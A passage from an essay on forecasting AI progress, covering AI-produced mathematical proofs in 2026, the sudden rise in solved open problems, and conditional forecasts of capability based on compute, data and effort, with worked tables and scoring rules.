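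These figures cover only successful attempts. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, or almost 11 for each one it reported as solved in full or in part. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost including failures was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is still very little compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

The most important October result was an exception. OpenAI's model proved part of what the Riemann hypothesis predicts, by showing that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a wide region where it might have had them. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more compute. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

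Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used for the proof. The work took about 41 days. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October, so the proof also built on a competitor's research. He wrote that he guided the early approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This gives some idea of the human effort but no way to measure it.

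Neither company has published the training compute for the unreleased models behind these proofs. Each attempt cost only a few hundred dollars, so unusual spending on each problem can't explain most of the October results, and their main cause must be a more capable model. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether that model was better because of a larger training run or better methods.

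### A steady trend and a sudden result

The general measures of AI ability showed no comparable jump. Even by Epoch AI's later, higher scores, GPT-6 Astra was only about three months ahead of trend.

The rate at which AI solved open problems changed far more abruptly. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. From 1975 to 2025, people solved about 1% of the top 300 each year. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved nearly a third, including 32 of the top 100. The previous record for the top 100 was four in a whole year. Some of the proofs may contain mistakes, but Binder thinks the change would be extraordinary even then.

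A gradual rise in ability can produce a jump like this if most open problems lie just beyond what models can do. Models then solve almost none of them until a slight improvement lets them solve many at once. The transatlantic speed record jumped in the same way once aeroplanes could cross the ocean. A forecaster extrapolating from the number of famous problems solved by AI would have seen only zeros until shortly before the number rose sharply.

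But the comparison with the general trend has a weakness, because the trend covers only released models. OpenAI and Anthropic used stronger models that they had not released, and those might score well above the trend.

FrontierMath was a better warning. Its scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, and most of that rise came before the Riemann hypothesis was solved. Todd had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having a new idea. This doubt was reasonable, since no benchmark of known answers can test it directly, but it turned out to be wrong. Forecasters had misjudged what a score meant for research, so predicting the score more accurately would not have corrected the error.

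The proof then pushed forecasts sharply in the other direction. Mowshowitz quotes a report that, within a week, the probability on a prediction market rose from 5% to more than 50% that someone would resolve P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, before 2028. He thought 5% had been too low, but that traders had overreacted.

### Whether forecasts have reduced surprise

Regular forecasts have helped most over short periods, on measures with a long and steady record. Brundage's forecast ranges for Atari worked for this reason, at least while compute kept growing. Todd reports that his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he had accepted the faster trend and stopped treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. Forecasters can learn from errors like these only if they wrote down a number first, as Brundage recommended.

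Forecasting has not prevented the largest surprises. The typical forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis were all years too late. Some came from experts and others from superforecasters, people with the best general forecasting records, who were usually further off than the experts. More forecasts of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

Brundage had asked for forecasts that gave separate results for different levels of input, but almost none of these did. His Atari forecast about learning from 5% of the data came close. The tournament asked about spending on compute, but not what score participants expected at each level of spending. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that any regular forecast is good enough, but the idea that forecasts should depend on inputs has hardly been tested.

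## Forecasts that state the compute, data and effort they assume

In 2014, a Go forecast of the kind Brundage wanted might have given one range of Elo ratings for a lone programmer with a desktop computer and another for 20 experts with a thousand processors. The forecaster would not have needed to predict that Google would soon fund a project like the second.

The idea goes back to Brundage's 2015 workshop paper *Modeling Progress in AI*, which proposed tracking several states of the art at once. He described four links between hardware and software that a model would need to include. Faster hardware lets the same algorithm reach a higher score. Better software lets a program use more processors. Improvements in either can make a program faster without making it better. More hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner.

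He also argued that a score means more if a non-expert can reach it than if a specialist has to tune the program by hand. But he didn't quantify these relationships, and few people followed up on the idea. Five years later, the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) still called modelling AI progress a goal that "has seen few efforts".

### Building a forecast

Enough estimates now exist to make a rough conditional forecast of general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153 on the index, in November 2025. Suppose a forecaster starts from that date and wants to predict the best score a year later.

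The forecaster first needs a rule for how scores respond to compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the team behind *AI 2027*, assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and that better software adds a fixed number each year. Ho and colleagues' average estimate implies about 9 points per tenfold increase. The leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold a year, which roughly matches the growth of the largest training runs. A fourfold increase is worth 5.4 points, so everything else must contribute about 8.6:

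score after one year = 153 + 9 × log₁₀(growth in training compute) + 8.6

In the lowest spending scenario, the largest training runs do not grow. In the middle one they grow fourfold, as usual. In the highest they double every quarter, growing 16-fold over the year. Anthropic reportedly doubled its total spending on compute between the first two quarters of 2026, though nobody knows whether it could keep that up.

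Finally, each scenario needs a range, because Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms could account for between 18% and 91% of the yearly gain. A tenfold increase in compute could therefore add as little as 2 points or as much as 19.

| Growth in training compute | If a tenfold increase adds 2 points | If it adds 9 points | If it adds 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166 | 162 | 156 |
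| 4× | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 16× | 168 | 172 | 178 |

Individual models also fall about 4 points above or below the trend, so the range for fourfold growth is roughly 163 to 171. The other two ranges are wider.

The middle row is the same in every column because the forecaster does not need to know how much compute and algorithms each contribute as long as spending grows at its usual rate. The forecast is much less certain when spending grows faster or slower than usual, which is when a conditional forecast would be most useful. Narrowing those ranges requires evidence from models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute.

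### Scoring it

The highest score in December 2026 was 173, 6 points above the middle forecast. One of those points comes from starting the forecast at Gemini 3 Pro's score, which was about a point below the trend.

The forecaster can divide up the error by putting the actual growth in compute into the same rule. If training compute grew fourfold, the spending assumption was right and the whole miss comes from the assumed response to compute. If it grew eightfold, the rule gives 169.7, so misjudged spending accounts for 2.7 points of the miss and the misjudged response for 3.3. Spending alone would explain the miss only if training compute had grown almost 19-fold.

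Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the figure. In May, Epoch AI expected the total compute of both companies to grow about fourfold again in 2026. METR, which saw Anthropic's records, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's speed-up, so most of the forecast error probably comes from the response. The test is also easier than a real forecast, because the 14-point trend includes 2026 scores that a forecaster in November 2025 would not have had.

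The spending assumption can be scored separately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Someone who extrapolated the fourfold rise during 2024 would have predicted 1.6 million for the end of 2025. By the rule above, that error amounts to only about a quarter of a point.

Forecasts of ranges need a different scoring rule, commonly the pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 95% chance that the result will be at most 171. If the result is higher, the penalty is 0.95 times the gap, so a result of 173 gives a penalty of 1.9. If it is lower, the penalty is 0.05 times the gap, so a result of 167 gives a penalty of 0.2. A forecaster who sets the limit absurdly high to be safe therefore still receives a small penalty each time.

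A single year's record tests only one row of the table. Tracking several states of the art is useful because developers release models of many sizes every year, and each size tests the forecast at a different level of compute.

### Adding effort and data

The rule above has no separate terms for effort and data, so its 8.6 points a year includes the effects of both. Effort was also the missing input for forecasting AlphaGo, because nobody knew how much a larger team should improve a Go program.

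METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates the effort needed to make progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, whose answers implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. An AI model's estimates of the work behind recent entries gave a similar figure, but METR considers both figures very uncertain.

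METR then gave AI agents the same problem and measured how much they improved the program as they spent more. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people would start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. In six runs costing more than $10,000 in total, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

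This is close to what Brundage meant by several states of the art, since the best way to improve the program depends on the budget. METR warns that the method suits problems where progress is fairly smooth. It would be much less useful for a project like AlphaGo, where a single idea, such as the value network, could matter more than hundreds of small improvements.

Forecasters have done less to model data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December 2025 version of the model behind the update above, assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. One of its developers thought that modelling data separately would probably make the forecast dates a bit later.

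### Predictions from smaller and earlier models

Developers already make conditional forecasts for their own use. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used much smaller training runs to predict GPT-4's final loss and its score on part of a programming test. A company can do this well because it knows its methods and can keep them fixed while changing the compute.

Outsiders have to compare models that differ in many ways besides compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of initial training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, a measure of what a good developer can achieve with that much compute. For 10^24 operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult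 mathematics problems.

They fitted these curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics problems, more than the intended 2% of new models beat the earliest curve, and the best achievable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The error in the share below the curve averaged 2.2 percentage points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute.

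This supports input-based forecasts over short periods, but the later periods lasted only three months each. Zhang and colleagues also tested each curve only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when somebody uses far more compute than anyone has before.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested that kind of extrapolation by predicting a model's success rate from models trained with less compute. On the benchmark it used, the forecasts were useful if some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

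Knowing who built a model also helps with forecasting. In a comparison in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple formula with compute and a separate starting level for each model family predicted slightly better than the framework's own method, which estimates underlying skills. A single trend line for the whole industry leaves out differences in efficiency between developers.

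### Models of when AI will reach a milestone

Some larger models use forecasts of investment, chip prices and algorithmic progress to predict when AI will reach a milestone. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, published in 2023, combined these forecasts to estimate the effective compute available each year, then compared it with the amount needed for transformative AI, the milestone Cotra's 2020 model also used. Users could change each assumption until Epoch AI switched off the controls in March 2024. With the default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

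The forecast's weakest part was its estimate of the compute required, which depended partly on how much more text a human judge would need than an ideal judge to tell a machine's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI took this ratio from a poll of its own staff, using a median of 53, with a 15% chance that it was below 10 and a 15% chance that it was above 290.

Forecasts like these can be scored one factor at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* did this for Cotra's 2020 model and a later one by Tom Davidson. According to the main findings, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve less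 than fourfold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

*AI 2027* seems to have followed the same pattern. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace when each category counted equally, and 75% when each prediction counted equally. The second average gave more weight to compute, because seven of the 15 predictions were about it, so the compute predictions probably did better than the rest. The forecasters wrote that most of their uncertainty about timing came from not knowing what a given amount of compute would achieve.

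Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated spending. Cotra and Davidson did better, perhaps because they had studied the economics of compute in detail.

A model with explicit inputs is also easier to correct. Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and algorithms. But the AI Futures forecasts still change quickly. Three months after the December release, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

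The mid-2026 update also clarifies that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which earlier versions had left unclear. If a government slows AI down, a late result will therefore not count against the model.

### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* comes closest to the forecasts Brundage asked for, because its web tool accepts any future path of compute and returns a path for METR's time horizon. In its model, compute helps twice. Larger training runs improve the next system directly, and more experiments produce better algorithms. With growth rates on a logarithmic scale, the published estimates give:

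growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the time horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year and doubles roughly every seven months, which matches the trend from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time rises to about 14 months if both only double each year. Staff also contribute to progress, so if a company kept hiring at its usual rate, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

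*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon, at 50% success, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the progress would have to happen after the slowdown.

The 0.454 comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and there are signs that the benefit of extra compute shrinks in larger models. Allowing for that increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The main forecast also assumes that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, does not limit progress. If AI assistance has become a major cause of faster progress, as METR concluded about Anthropic from partly redacted evidence, the forecast is probably too slow.

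### Obstacles

Developers rarely publish their inputs, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI could do this fairly well for OpenAI, which had disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion of spending on cloud computing in 2025 was similar. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo, and for Google DeepMind it had to guess what share of Google's chips the laboratory used.

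Rough estimates may still be good enough. By the rule above, getting training compute wrong by a factor of two changes the forecast by only 2.7 points, or a little over two months of progress. Even if compute matters as much as Ho and colleagues' estimates allow, the error is about 6 points.

Abilities also respond unevenly to scale. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger model often scored lower than a smaller one before developers had trained it further for particular uses. The best scores after that training rose much more consistently with compute, so it is safer to forecast the best result for a given amount of compute than a particular model's result. Even the best result is hard to forecast in mathematics, where the relationship between compute and scores kept changing. Such forecasts also don't show when a slightly higher score will suddenly let AI solve hundreds of open problems.

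New kinds of input are harder to account for. A 2021 forecast based on training compute would have had no term for letting a model reason longer before it answers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* still leaves out the compute used to run models, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that a single training-compute figure determines ability "increasingly fraught". Forecasters can state budgets in dollars, as METR does, so that spending on any new input still counts, but they wouldn't know how much that input would help. If new models kept beating the forecast for their level of compute, that would at least show that the old rule for predicting ability from compute no longer worked.

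The last obstacle, which Yudkowsky raised about AlphaGo, is that nobody may be able to predict a large project's budget. A conditional forecast avoids part of this problem by stating what a large budget would achieve without predicting that anyone will spend it, but it still has to extrapolate from smaller projects. AlphaGo used far more hardware than any earlier Go program, so a forecast based on those programs might have been unreliable even if it had assumed a budget as large as DeepMind's.

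Budgets at the largest AI companies are now easier to anticipate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total supply. For their compute to continue quadrupling, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.
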